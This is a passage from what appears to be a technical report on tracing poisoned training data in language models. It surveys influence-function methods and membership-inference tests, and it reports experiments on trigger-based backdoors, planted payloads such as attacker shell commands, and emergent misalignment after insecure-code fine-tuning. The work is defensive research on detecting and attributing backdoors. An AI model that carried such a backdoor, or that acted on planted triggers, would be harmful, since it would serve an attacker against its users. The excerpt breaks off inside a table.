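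The investigator does this computation once and can reuse the results for later queries. For each query, the program can apply both inverses to the query's gradient before scoring any documents, giving a vector *s*. The score of a document *z* is then *s*ᵀ∇ℓ(*z*, θ_pt), which takes one gradient and one dot product to compute.

Even this is too slow for a whole corpus. With a language model of 93.6 million parameters, Chen and colleagues needed 0.94 seconds per pretraining sentence. At that rate, a billion sentences would take about 30 years without parallel machines, so the investigator still has to start from a candidate set.

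### Tests of the two-stage formula

Chen and colleagues tested their scores on small image classifiers by removing pretraining examples, repeating both training stages, and comparing the actual changes with the predicted ones. One classifier was pretrained to tell birds from frogs, then fine-tuned on the other eight classes of a standard image collection. With the pretrained layers frozen, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.62 for this classifier and 0.47 for one trained on handwritten digits. When fine-tuning updated every layer of the bird-and-frog classifier, the case closest to a chat model, the correlation fell to 0.40. Leaving out the curvature reduced the digit classifier's correlation from 0.47 to 0.17.

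For language models, Bao and colleagues first checked how well EK-FAC approximates a slower calculation, conjugate gradient. They trained a model with about 1.6 million parameters in its main layers in a single stage on a small text collection. They then ranked 500 candidate texts for each of ten queries. The table gives the Spearman correlation with conjugate gradient's ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated.

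| Method | Correlation | Set-up time | Time per query |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conjugate gradient (the reference) | – | none | 15 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, feed-forward layers only | 0.523 | 1.1 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| LiSSA, another iterative method | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Product of the gradients, no curvature | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |

EK-FAC saves enough time per query to make up for its set-up time after about five queries. Its results have a correlation of 0.612 with those from conjugate gradient, but both methods rely on the same influence formula, so the correlation shows only that EK-FAC is a fair approximation of that formula. Bao and colleagues did not retrain this model without the top-ranked texts.

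They then tested the assumption that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained parameters. In two pairs of models, BLOOM-560m with its fine-tuned version BLOOMZ-560m and Pythia-2.8b with dolly-v2-3b, the distance between the weights was at most 8% of the norm of the pretrained weights. With α = 0.0001, the penalty would have added 0.018 to the first pair's final fine-tuning loss of 1.61 and 0.005 to the second pair's loss of 0.82.

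This makes the assumption plausible, but the second check is easy to pass with such a small α. The same α also implies heavy fading, since a direction with a curvature of only 0.0009 would keep just 10% of a shift. The measured distance doesn't show which value of α best describes real fine-tuning, and neither pair of models had gone through RL.

The main test of the two-stage formula used BLOOMZ-560m, which its developers had fine-tuned on many tasks in one stage. Bao and colleagues asked it questions such as where a certain person was born, then ranked sentences by their influence on the answer. The sentences came from a dataset of encyclopedia text that stood in for the Wikipedia part of BLOOM's pretraining data. A method did well if it ranked sentences stating the fact near the top. The two-stage formula beat the single-stage formula, BM25 and two similarity measures, but even the best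 results were far from perfect.

The result depended on damping. The two-stage formula clearly outperformed the single-stage formula and a plain product of gradients at damping values of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, but did little better than either at 10⁻⁴. This is because curvature hardly affects the ranking when damping is that high. For example, if two directions have curvatures of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the inverse gives the flatter direction almost ten times the weight of the other with damping of 10⁻⁸, but only 9% more with damping of 10⁻⁴. Bao and colleagues could compare damping values because they knew the right answers. An investigator looking for unknown poison would have to choose the damping some other way, perhaps by testing it on known facts first.

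This test traced facts after one fine-tuning stage and involved no poison. It was also easier than a real investigation because each candidate set consisted of the correct sentences plus at most 300 others, so there was no search step that could have missed them. The sentences counted as correct were those that stated the fact, which may not be the ones that taught it to the model.

A case study by the same team shows that a document can rank first without supporting the model's answer. They asked dolly-v2-3b where fortune cookies originated, and it answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score explains that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and describes a very similar cookie from nineteenth-century Japan. In a poisoning case, the highest-ranked documents might likewise include pages about the right subject that the attacker didn't write.

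### Following the path of training

The formulas so far describe where each training stage ended. Another family of methods, known as unrolling, follows the steps by which the model got there. In ordinary gradient descent, each step subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η. If a document has shifted a parameter, then a later step on other data, with curvature *h*, multiplies the shift by

1 − η*h*

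With η = 0.01 and *h* = 1, each step keeps 99% of the shift, so 37% remains after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. Because unrolling follows the shift through each step, it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, and it can account for a document's position in the run and for a change of data between stages. Exact unrolling requires every intermediate set of parameters.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, present a cheaper version called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Over a segment of *K* steps, the repeated multiplication then becomes

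exp(−η*Kh*)

To score a pretraining document, SOURCE calculates the shift the document had caused when pretraining ended and multiplies it by this factor for fine-tuning. If training consists of a single segment, the method reduces approximately to an ordinary influence function with damping of 1/(η*K*). The learning rate and the number of steps then determine the damping, so the investigator doesn't have to guess it.

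Setting α = 1/(η*K*) makes this formula agree with the distance-penalty formula when the curvature is low. The table shows the share of a shift that each formula predicts will survive fine-tuning when α and η*K* both equal 1.

| Curvature of fine-tuning loss, *h* | Distance penalty: α/(*h* + α) | SOURCE: exp(−η*Kh*) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.01% |

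The SOURCE and two-stage formulas differ greatly in directions of high curvature. If SOURCE is more accurate, the two-stage influence function gives too much weight to effects that fine-tuning has erased, which could rank clean documents too high. The effects of poisoning that survive fine-tuning probably lie mostly in the flat directions, where the formulas agree.

SOURCE needs several checkpoints, along with the learning rates and the number of steps in each segment. Bae and colleagues used at most six checkpoints. The method averages over the places in a segment where a document could have appeared, so it doesn't need each document's position in the data order, but it also can't distinguish early documents from late ones within a segment. A developer who suspects that early poison has faded would need more segments.

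With N checkpoints, the curvature calculations take about N times as much compute as those for an ordinary EK-FAC influence function. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment needs only one curvature calculation per segment.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters, and it generally predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did. Their largest model was a language model, but they tested two-stage training only on image classifiers. In one case, a model learned to recognise digits rotated by several angles and then trained on digits rotated by a different angle. SOURCE did better than influence functions at predicting how removing first-stage images would affect the final model. This advantage has not been tested on a pretrained language model after SFT and DPO. Bao and colleagues wanted to compare SOURCE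 with their own method, but no implementation was available.

### Exact replay

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence function exactly instead of approximating it. Their method replays training backwards:

1. Start from the final parameters and calculate the query's gradient.
2. Load the saved state from just before the last training step, together with the batch of data used in that step.
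3. Calculate how a small change in each document's weight would have altered the query through that step.
4. Carry the gradient back across the step, and repeat until reaching the start of training.
5. Add up each document's contributions from all the steps.

This needs a much fuller record than SOURCE does. The developer must know the exact order of the batches and be able to reproduce the run deterministically, including the optimizer's state, which holds running averages of past gradients. The developer doesn't have to store every state, because the program can recompute missing states from saved ones.

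Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's weight changes the gradient of the result only slightly. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom often fixed this by treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the replay then can't score documents used in those steps. RL would cause more trouble, because a tiny change in the parameters can make the model sample a different word, which can change the rest of its answer.

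When the conditions hold, MAGIC's predictions are very accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions by training small added matrices. On Gemma-2B, EK-FAC and another common approximation did no better than chance. MAGIC's accuracy fell as more of the data was removed, because the method extrapolates from a small change in weights.

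The language-model tests covered only fine-tuning data, with no later training stage. They also removed examples at random, whereas an investigator would remove a group chosen for its shared effect on one behaviour. If a backdoor appears only above a certain number of poison documents, even an exact derivative could mispredict the effect of removing the whole group.

The other obstacle is cost, because one query takes three to five times as much computing as the training run. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million, so a single replay would cost $8 million to $14 million if this ratio held. Retraining the model once without the suspected documents would be cheaper, but it would test only that group, while a replay scores every document in the run, including any that a text search missed.

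An investigator with many test prompts can avoid running a separate replay for each one. One replay can measure any weighted combination of queries, so Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, choose a small number of combinations and reconstruct approximate scores for each query. They have tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. If a hundred prompts all contain the same trigger, the investigator can average them into one query and run one replay. Separate scores would be more useful when there are several triggers and the investigator wants to know whether they all came from the same documents.

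## How accurately attribution scores find the responsible data

Influence scores rest on mathematical assumptions that language models don't meet, so only experiments can show whether the scores are accurate enough for tracing. Sindlinger and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the company's problem. They worked with pretraining data and retrained their models to confirm which sentences caused a behaviour.

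### A controlled test on pretraining data

The experiment had four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest of the corpus.
2. Pretrain one model on the whole corpus and another, with the same starting parameters, on the corpus without those sentences.
3. Give both models a correct sentence and one or more incorrect versions of it. Keep only the cases that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
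4. Score a sample of training sentences for each remaining case, and count how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contain the property.

Earlier tests, such as the one by Bao and colleagues, had no equivalent of the third step.

The table gives the best precision among three influence methods, and how BM25 compared. The models were trained on either 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, an open text collection, or 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

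| Property | Example | Precision in the top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% | Lower |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | About equal |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
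| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 26% | Lower |

BM25 found reflexives perfectly because searching for "himself" is enough, as searching for a rare trigger string would be. For facts, the scoring rule put BM25 at a disadvantage by subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France". This left only the word "France", which many irrelevant sentences contain. BM25 did much better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

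Facts were also hard to trace because the models had several ways to learn them. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one. The retrained model lost only 261 of the facts, so it must have inferred or guessed the others from different text. A planted opinion about a car maker is probably more like one of these facts than like a grammatical pattern, since the web contains a lot of related material. A link between a rare string and a command has few other possible sources, so it may be easier to trace.

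Many of the highest-ranked sentences that lacked the property were still related to it. For "the boy hurt himself", a model could draw on a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee". For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these sentences may have contributed to what the model learned. Sindlinger and colleagues describe work by Dai and others on 15 grammatical patterns, in which removing the most influential sentences without the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Unpoisoned pages about shell scripts may similarly have helped a poisoned model learn to write the attacker's command, so a high score for such a page could be correct without helping to identify the attacker.

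Other results look like artefacts. About 22% of the top-ranked sentences for Wikipedia facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team blames this on dividing each score by the length of the gradient, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. On web data, the same adjustment could rank captions and menu items higher.

These are small GPT-2-style models, trained once for each setting and not fine-tuned afterwards. For the factual tests, the team added all the relevant sentences to a fixed sample of 5 million others, so the relevant sentences made up a larger share of the sample than of the full corpus. Precision in the top ten also doesn't measure recall. If eight of the top ten results were poison documents, the company would have an excellent start but could still have hundreds left to find.

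### Contrastive scores and the choice of query

Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by a contrastive score. If *I*(*z*, *s*) is the influence of training sentence *z* on the model's preference for sentence *s*, then

Δ*I*(*z*) = *I*(*z*, correct sentence) − *I*(*z*, incorrect sentence)

A training sentence about boys or injuries affects "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" about equally, so most of its effect cancels in the contrast between the two. This contrast was essential for reflexives and for words that need a negative, but for the other properties, using the correct sentence alone gave much the same ranking.

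The query φ is a similar contrast, but an investigator who doesn't know the trigger may have no suitable second prompt for it. The investigator could instead contrast two answers to the same prompt, but that requires knowing what the model should have answered. This is fairly easy if the payload is a shell command, because the investigator can write the correct command. It is harder if the payload is gibberish or a slanted opinion, because neither has a single correct counterpart.

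Accuracy also depends on which part of the model's response the investigator traces. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports tests on backdoors planted in the fine-tuning data of models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. In one test, ranking examples by gradient similarity gave an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than chance, when the query was the loss on the whole response. The AUC rose to 0.73 when the query was the margin in favour of the chosen answer. Precision among the top 5% of examples rose from 15% to 34%, compared with 11% for random selection. The response also included an explanation, which probably outweighed the signal from the answer. If the payload is a long command that fetches a script, tracing only the server's address might work better.

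### Tests with planted poison in fine-tuning data

Researchers have tested attribution on deliberate poison mostly in fine-tuning data, where they can plant examples cheaply and score every one. The most striking results come from Representation Gradient Tracing, which Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* in October 2025. Ordinary influence methods compare gradients with respect to the model's parameters. This method compares the model's internal activity at a single layer:

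1. Run the model on a training example and record the activity at the last token of the prompt. This vector summarises the prompt, including any trigger.
2. Calculate how the activity at the first token of the response would have to change to lower the loss. This second vector is a gradient with respect to activity.
3. Join the two vectors into a signature for the example.
4. Do the same for the prompt and response under investigation, and rank the training examples by the cosine similarity of their signatures to this one.

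The program chooses the layer by looking for where activity changes most from one layer to the next, and otherwise uses the last layer.

For the backdoor test, Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of 5,000 ordinary instruction examples by putting the trigger "TY" at the start of each poisoned prompt and changing the sentiment of its response. They ran two other tests, one with harmful answers among 5,000 examples and one with a false chemical symbol for silver among 1,000. The table gives precision in the top ten for Qwen2.5-7B, which was fine-tuned in one stage on the poisoned data and not trained further. LESS is a gradient-similarity method that adjusts for the optimizer.

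| Planted data | Share of examples | Influence function | LESS | Representation Gradient Tracing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False symbol for silver | 10% | 97.5% | 55.1% | 98.6% |
| Harmful answers | 5% | 3.5% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Backdoor | 5% | 2.3% | 24.2% | 100% |

In the backdoor test, the new method had a precision of 99.7% among the top 250 examples. LESS had a precision of 7.7%, and the influence function had 4.8%, which is about what random selection would give. Results were similar for two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

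The parameter-based methods failed on the backdoor because the poisoned and clean examples were so alike. They came from the same dataset, with the same range of subjects and formats. A parameter gradient combines contributions from every token of the response, so features the examples share can hide the attacker's small change. Shorter responses also tend to produce larger gradients, whatever they contain. Harmful answers differ from ordinary ones throughout, which gave LESS a much larger difference to detect. The new method instead measures activity just after the trigger and just as the altered response begins.

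The method relies on a boundary between prompt and response, which limits its use on web pages. A note about a software change, for example, has no such boundary, so it is unclear where to measure the activity. Averaging over all tokens would avoid the choice, but it made the method less accurate when Li and colleagues tried it. The poisoned examples also all had the same trigger in the same position, whereas Hu and colleagues scattered theirs through varied prose.

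Speed would be less of a problem. For a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, the harmful-data test took 0.43 hours, compared with 140 hours for LESS. At the faster rate, scoring a million candidates of similar length would take three or four days on the same hardware.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look for poison without tracing any particular behaviour. They calculate each fine-tuning example's gradient at the model's output layer and measure how evenly it spreads over directions. Poisoned examples had more evenly spread gradients, perhaps because they train the model on the ordinary task and the backdoor at once. In tests on Llama-2-7B with 10% poison, the filter caught every poisoned example in four question-answering datasets, but in the hardest dataset only 54% to 58% of the flagged examples were poison. When the datasets contained no poison, the filter still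 flagged 2.8% of examples on average, and 10.6% in the hardest dataset. Zhao and colleagues have not tested it on pretraining data, and a varied web corpus could contain many harmless pages with unusual gradients.

### Behaviour far from its cause

In all these tests, the planted examples resembled the behaviour they caused. Emergent misalignment is harder to trace. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious advice or say that AI should rule humans, even though the training examples contain neither.

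In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied two models that other researchers had made this way, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses each example's gradient from the last four blocks of the network and does not correct for curvature. They used it to compare harmful answers that each model gave to questions unrelated to code with 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. Insecure examples tended to score higher than secure ones, with an AUC of 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral.

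Gradients can therefore connect a behaviour to data that doesn't visibly resemble it, though the connection was weak for Qwen. Some of the difference could reflect familiarity with the text, because the models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones. A model trained on a mix of both would give a cleaner comparison.

The result depended heavily on which model supplied the gradients. Gradients taken from the models before their insecure-code training gave AUCs of 0.552 and 0.431. When Reddy and colleagues used the misaligned Mistral model to score Qwen's harmful answers, the AUC was still 0.832. When they used the misaligned Qwen model to score Mistral's, it was 0.247, so the secure example usually scored higher than the insecure one. An investigator who substituted another model for the real one could get a largely reversed ranking.

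Tracing emergent misalignment further back, to pretraining, takes a different method. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that pretraining teaches a model about villainous characters and that narrow fine-tuning then brings them out. They worked with four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters:

1. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, to find features that were more active after harmful fine-tuning than after harmless fine-tuning.
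2. They artificially strengthened the most relevant-looking features. One of them made a well-behaved 27-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.
3. They ranked a million web documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data by how strongly each one activated the features that had worked.

The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of abuse and control, and sarcastic political blogs. The second step shows that the features can cause the behaviour, but the third shows only that certain documents activate the features, not that the models learned the features from them.

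As a partial check, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the documents they had found. For 21 of 23 features, this made the feature more active, but it did not reliably make the model misaligned. When a language model rewrote the documents' content as questions and answers, fine-tuning on those produced misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for similar material based on random documents in the same setting.

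Testing suspected documents by fine-tuning a clean model on them takes much less computation than pretraining, but this experiment suggests that a negative result would be only weak evidence that the documents weren't responsible. A document could help form a feature during pretraining and still fail to bring out the behaviour when a finished chat model trains on it. Vetter and colleagues say the direct test, adding or removing such documents during pretraining, required more computation than they had available.

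### Many documents that teach the same thing

If 250 documents all teach the same link, each can have little influence, because the others would teach it anyway. For illustration, suppose that the log-odds of the payload grow with the number of poison documents *n* like this:

φ(*n*) = *c* ln(1 + *n*)

If there is only one poison document, removing it lowers φ by 0.69*c*. If there are 250, removing one lowers φ by only 0.004*c*, about 170 times less. The 250 individual effects add up to roughly 1.0*c*, but removing all the documents together would lower φ by 5.5*c*. Even if the individual scores were perfectly accurate, their sum would miss over 80% of the group's effect. The real relationship may have a different shape, but the sum still understates the group's effect whenever each additional document raises φ by less than the last.

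A small score can still identify a responsible document if innocent documents score lower, but errors in the scores can easily hide a small real effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, in a single stage, on invented facts such as the output of a made-up function. Each fact appeared in one to 50 differently worded documents. In some versions they added distractors, documents that copied the format of the test question but concerned something else.

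With 50 such facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 50 reduced the recall of EK-FAC influence functions from 0.70 to 0.45. The recall of TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 did well throughout because the invented function names were distinctive search terms.

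Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way the methods handle individual tokens. Confident predictions weaken the gradients of training documents as well as that of the query. If *p* is the probability of the correct next token, the ordinary loss, −log *p*, and the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), have gradients that differ only in size:

gradient of the loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

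When the model predicts a token with probability *p* = 0.99, the loss gradient is only 1% as large as the log-odds gradient. The tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the document's score, and most of the score comes from unpredictable filler. A fixed command in a poison document would have this problem, because a model with a strong backdoor already assigns it high probability. Random gibberish may avoid the problem because its tokens remain hard to predict.

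Averaging over a whole document then dilutes any remaining signal. Yu and colleagues used log-odds gradients and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, these changes together raised the recall of a simple gradient product from 0.01 to 1.00. Either change alone raised it to about a third. Both changes could help with short poisoned comments on long pages. However, the best number of tokens differed between tasks, and an investigator has no known answers to use in choosing it.

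Two other remedies seem worth trying, although neither has been tested directly. An investigator could score documents at an earlier checkpoint, where the model was less certain of the payload and the relevant gradients were larger. They could also group near-duplicates, which works best for copied text, and add up the scores within each group. If the errors are independent, adding 250 scores multiplies the signal by 250 but the typical error by only about 16.

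### High scores and the effect of intervening

A ranking that finds relevant data may still not predict the effect of removing it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learned to decline unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the supervised fine-tuning examples, then repeated the fine-tuning with those examples deleted or given double weight. The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the responses in the selected examples to either decline or answer changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting random examples did.

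Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find examples relevant to a behaviour even when they fail to predict the effects of reweighting training examples. This is a mixed result for tracing, because the investigator mainly needs to find the right documents, but the company would like to know whether deleting them will help.

Deletion had clearer effects in other experiments. When Yu and colleagues removed the training documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on an existing set of factual questions fell by 30%. With their two changes to the scoring, it fell by 46%. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a large instruction dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Jailbreak attacks succeeded 37% of the time against a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the remainder, compared with 47.7% for a model trained on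 everything.

The kind of behaviour probably explains part of the difference. A model can learn from thousands of scattered examples to decline questions, so deleting a few leaves many others. It usually learns a particular fact from fewer examples. A backdoor with a rare trigger should be more like a fact in this respect, so deletion should have more effect, provided the investigator finds most of the poisoned documents.

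Different attribution methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. For example, a company under suspicion might prefer a ranking that points to an outside data supplier. The findings would be more convincing if investigators chose their methods before seeing any results and reported all of them.

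### What carries over to pretraining poison

None of these experiments planted poison in pretraining and then traced it after SFT, DPO and RL. The findings about how scores fail are the most likely to apply to that case, because they follow from the mathematics of gradients or from ordinary properties of text. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss as SFT, so the gradients of well-learned tokens vanish there too. Long web pages should dilute the signal more than short training examples do, and attribution should be split among hundreds of poison documents as it was among repeated facts. The need for a narrow query doesn't depend on the training stage.

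The near-perfect precision on fine-tuning backdoors is much less likely to carry over. In those tests, one example in 20 was poisoned, there was a clear boundary between prompt and response, and no training followed the poisoning. The company's poison is probably far rarer, and later training has changed the model's parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues' results are a better guide to accuracy on pretraining data, but they come from models tested before any post-training had weakened the traces of that data.

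The implications of the emergent misalignment results are less clear. Reddy and colleagues found little signal in models that had not yet learned the behaviour. But a poisoned pretrained model has learned the link between the poison and the payload in some form, even if it rarely produces the payload before SFT. Its gradients may therefore already reflect that link, though nobody has checked whether they match those of the fine-tuned model.

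A team like Hu and colleagues could run the missing experiment fairly easily, because they know exactly which documents they poisoned and tested their models after every training stage. Scoring the same mixture of poisoned and clean documents with the model from each stage would show how much each stage reduces attribution accuracy. SimpleLoRIF processed 939,343 instruction examples in about an hour on eight processors, and at that speed even a million documents per stage would be feasible. That speed was measured on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the same size as the smallest model Hu and colleagues trained.

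## What membership inference can and cannot establish

An influence function gives a score to any text, including a page the model was never trained on. An investigator without the corpus therefore needs to know whether a suspicious page was in the training data. Membership inference estimates this from the model's behaviour.

A developer with complete training records doesn't need membership inference, because it can search them for the suspected page. The method is useful when the corpus is lost, disputed or undisclosed. For example, a company whose model outputs gibberish may have deleted its web crawl and later found a suspicious page in a public archive. A data supplier may deny having delivered certain files. An outsider with only the model's weights has no corpus to search.

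A positive result shows that a page was in the training data, but not that it caused the behaviour. If the company trained on a billion pages, a perfect membership test would give a positive result for all of them, even though nearly all have nothing to do with the gibberish. Showing that a page contributed to the behaviour requires attribution and a removal test.

The backdoor may also be better evidence than a membership score. Suppose an archived page contains ten rare punctuation marks and the address of an attacker's server, and the model produces that address after those marks. This would be very unlikely unless the model trained on that page or another from the same campaign. A membership test could only help determine which of these pages the model saw, and it is poorly suited to this because training on one page also makes the model assign higher probability to near copies.

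### Three tests

The loss test calculates the model's average loss on the text's *T* tokens:

loss(*x*) = −(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(token *t* | the tokens before it)

In a loss test, the investigator treats a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below some cut-off, because training lowers the loss on the texts it uses. The test can be wrong because some texts are harder to predict than others. A model can easily predict a standard copyright notice on a page that wasn't in its training data, and it predicts random characters badly even after training on them. The poison behind the company's problem is mostly random tokens, so a loss test would probably miss it.

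The lowest-probability-token test, known as Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, such as the lowest 20%, on the assumption that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words the model gives very low probability. Suppose two texts have ten tokens each. In the first, the model gives every token a probability of 0.27. In the second, nine tokens have a probability of 0.5 and one has 0.001. The average loss is 1.31 for both, but the two least likely tokens have an average log-probability of −1.31 in the first text and −3.80 in the second. The test would therefore rate the first text as the likelier member. It still doesn't correct for texts that are hard to predict throughout.

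The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) does correct for difficulty, by asking how similar models behave on the same text:

1. Train many reference models in the same way as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. About half of them will have seen any given text *x*.
2. Measure each reference model's loss on *x*. Fit one normal curve to the losses of the models that saw it, and another to the losses of those that didn't.
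3. Measure the target model's loss on *x*, written *f*(*x*), and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second:

Λ(*x*) = *p*_in(*f*(*x*)) / *p*_out(*f*(*x*))

Suppose models trained on a page have an average loss of 2.9 on it, other models average 3.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.85, it lies 0.5 standard deviations below the first average and 1.5 below the second. That loss is exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−1.5²/2) = *e*, or about 2.7, times as likely if the model was trained on the page than if it was not. This is weak evidence if few of the candidate pages were in the corpus.

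### Strong attacks on pretrained models

LiRA takes a lot of compute, so for years researchers mostly tried less demanding attacks on language models, and those often did no better than guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models revealed too little about their training data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by pretraining more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on texts from C4, a public collection of web pages. Each attack used 128 reference models. The largest models trained on about 20 billion tokens, and none of the models had any further training after pretraining.

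When the models saw each text once, as is common in pretraining, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The highest AUC came from a model with 85 million parameters, while the 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.553, so the AUC did not rise steadily with size. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2% in the one setting the team tested, so adding more would probably not have helped much. If every text behaved like the page in the numerical example above, the AUC would be about 0.76, so the real curves overlapped even more than the ones in that example.

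An investigator who wants to show that a particular page was in the training data needs very few false positives, so the highest-scoring texts matter most. For the model with 140 million parameters, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were members of the training set. The pool held about 7 million members and 7 million non-members, so a cut-off at that point catches about 0.01% of the members and wrongly flags about 0.004% of the non-members. More than a quarter of the flagged texts would be false positives, even though half the texts in the pool were members.

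The results for single texts were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack on 64 target models trained on a given text and recorded how often it correctly identified the text as a member. This probability had an average standard deviation of 14 percentage points across the targets, enough to reverse many verdicts. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also found that repeated runs flagged different sets of examples at extremely low false-positive rates, although the overall ranking stayed informative. It recommends using LiRA to rank examples, not to pick out a small set from a single run.

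A published false-positive rate may also not apply to the page in question. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) points out that standard evaluations use one cut-off for all texts, so the rate holds for the whole population and not for each text. An attack with an overall rate of 1% could wrongly flag an unusual kind of page 10% of the time, and poison pages are often unusual. Hayes and colleagues say that calibrating false positives in real cases is an unresolved problem because it requires data or cooperation from developers and data owners.

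Few investigators could afford to run the attack on a large model. At $2.75 million per training run, 128 reference models the size of the largest Olmo 3 would cost about $350 million. Borrowing existing models instead is difficult because a good reference model would have to be trained on nearly the same data but without the suspicious text, and an outsider has no way to arrange that. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) reports that suitable reference models for existing open models can't be found, which weakens tests that depend on them.

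### How dates inflated earlier results

Several earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 on pretrained models, with tests that needed much less compute. The researchers usually didn't know what was in the training data, so they inferred membership from dates. In the WikiMIA benchmark, for example, Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cut-off counted as members, and articles from after it counted as non-members.

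A program could tell many older articles from newer ones by looking for recent years, names or events, without running the model. A membership test could also score highly because newer articles contain unfamiliar names, even if the model had never seen any of the older articles. When researchers drew members and non-members at random from the same source, most of the apparent success disappeared.

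In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) test whether membership classifiers detect more than surface differences between texts. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations and compared them with a "blind" classifier that saw only word frequencies and other surface features. On a harder version of WikiMIA, classifiers trained on Qwen2-7B's activations reached an AUC of up to 0.78, well above the blind classifier. On two parts of Tulu 3's post-training data, where dates didn't separate members from non-members, the best AUCs were only 0.55 and 0.61.

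If an investigator compares suspected poison pages with ordinary web pages, any difference in the model's loss could come from the suspected pages' odd content. The comparison pages should be like the suspected pages in every respect, except that the model can't have seen them. For a planted product comment, the investigator could write new comments in the same style about the same product. A lower loss on the original would then suggest that the model saw that wording somewhere, though perhaps on a different page.

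### Copies and order

*Hubble* (2025) avoids the date problem by randomly choosing which texts to insert into a pretraining corpus and how many times. The largest model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, with no post-training. The table gives the AUC of the plain loss test for three kinds of inserted text.

| Copies in the corpus | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Exam questions |
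|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
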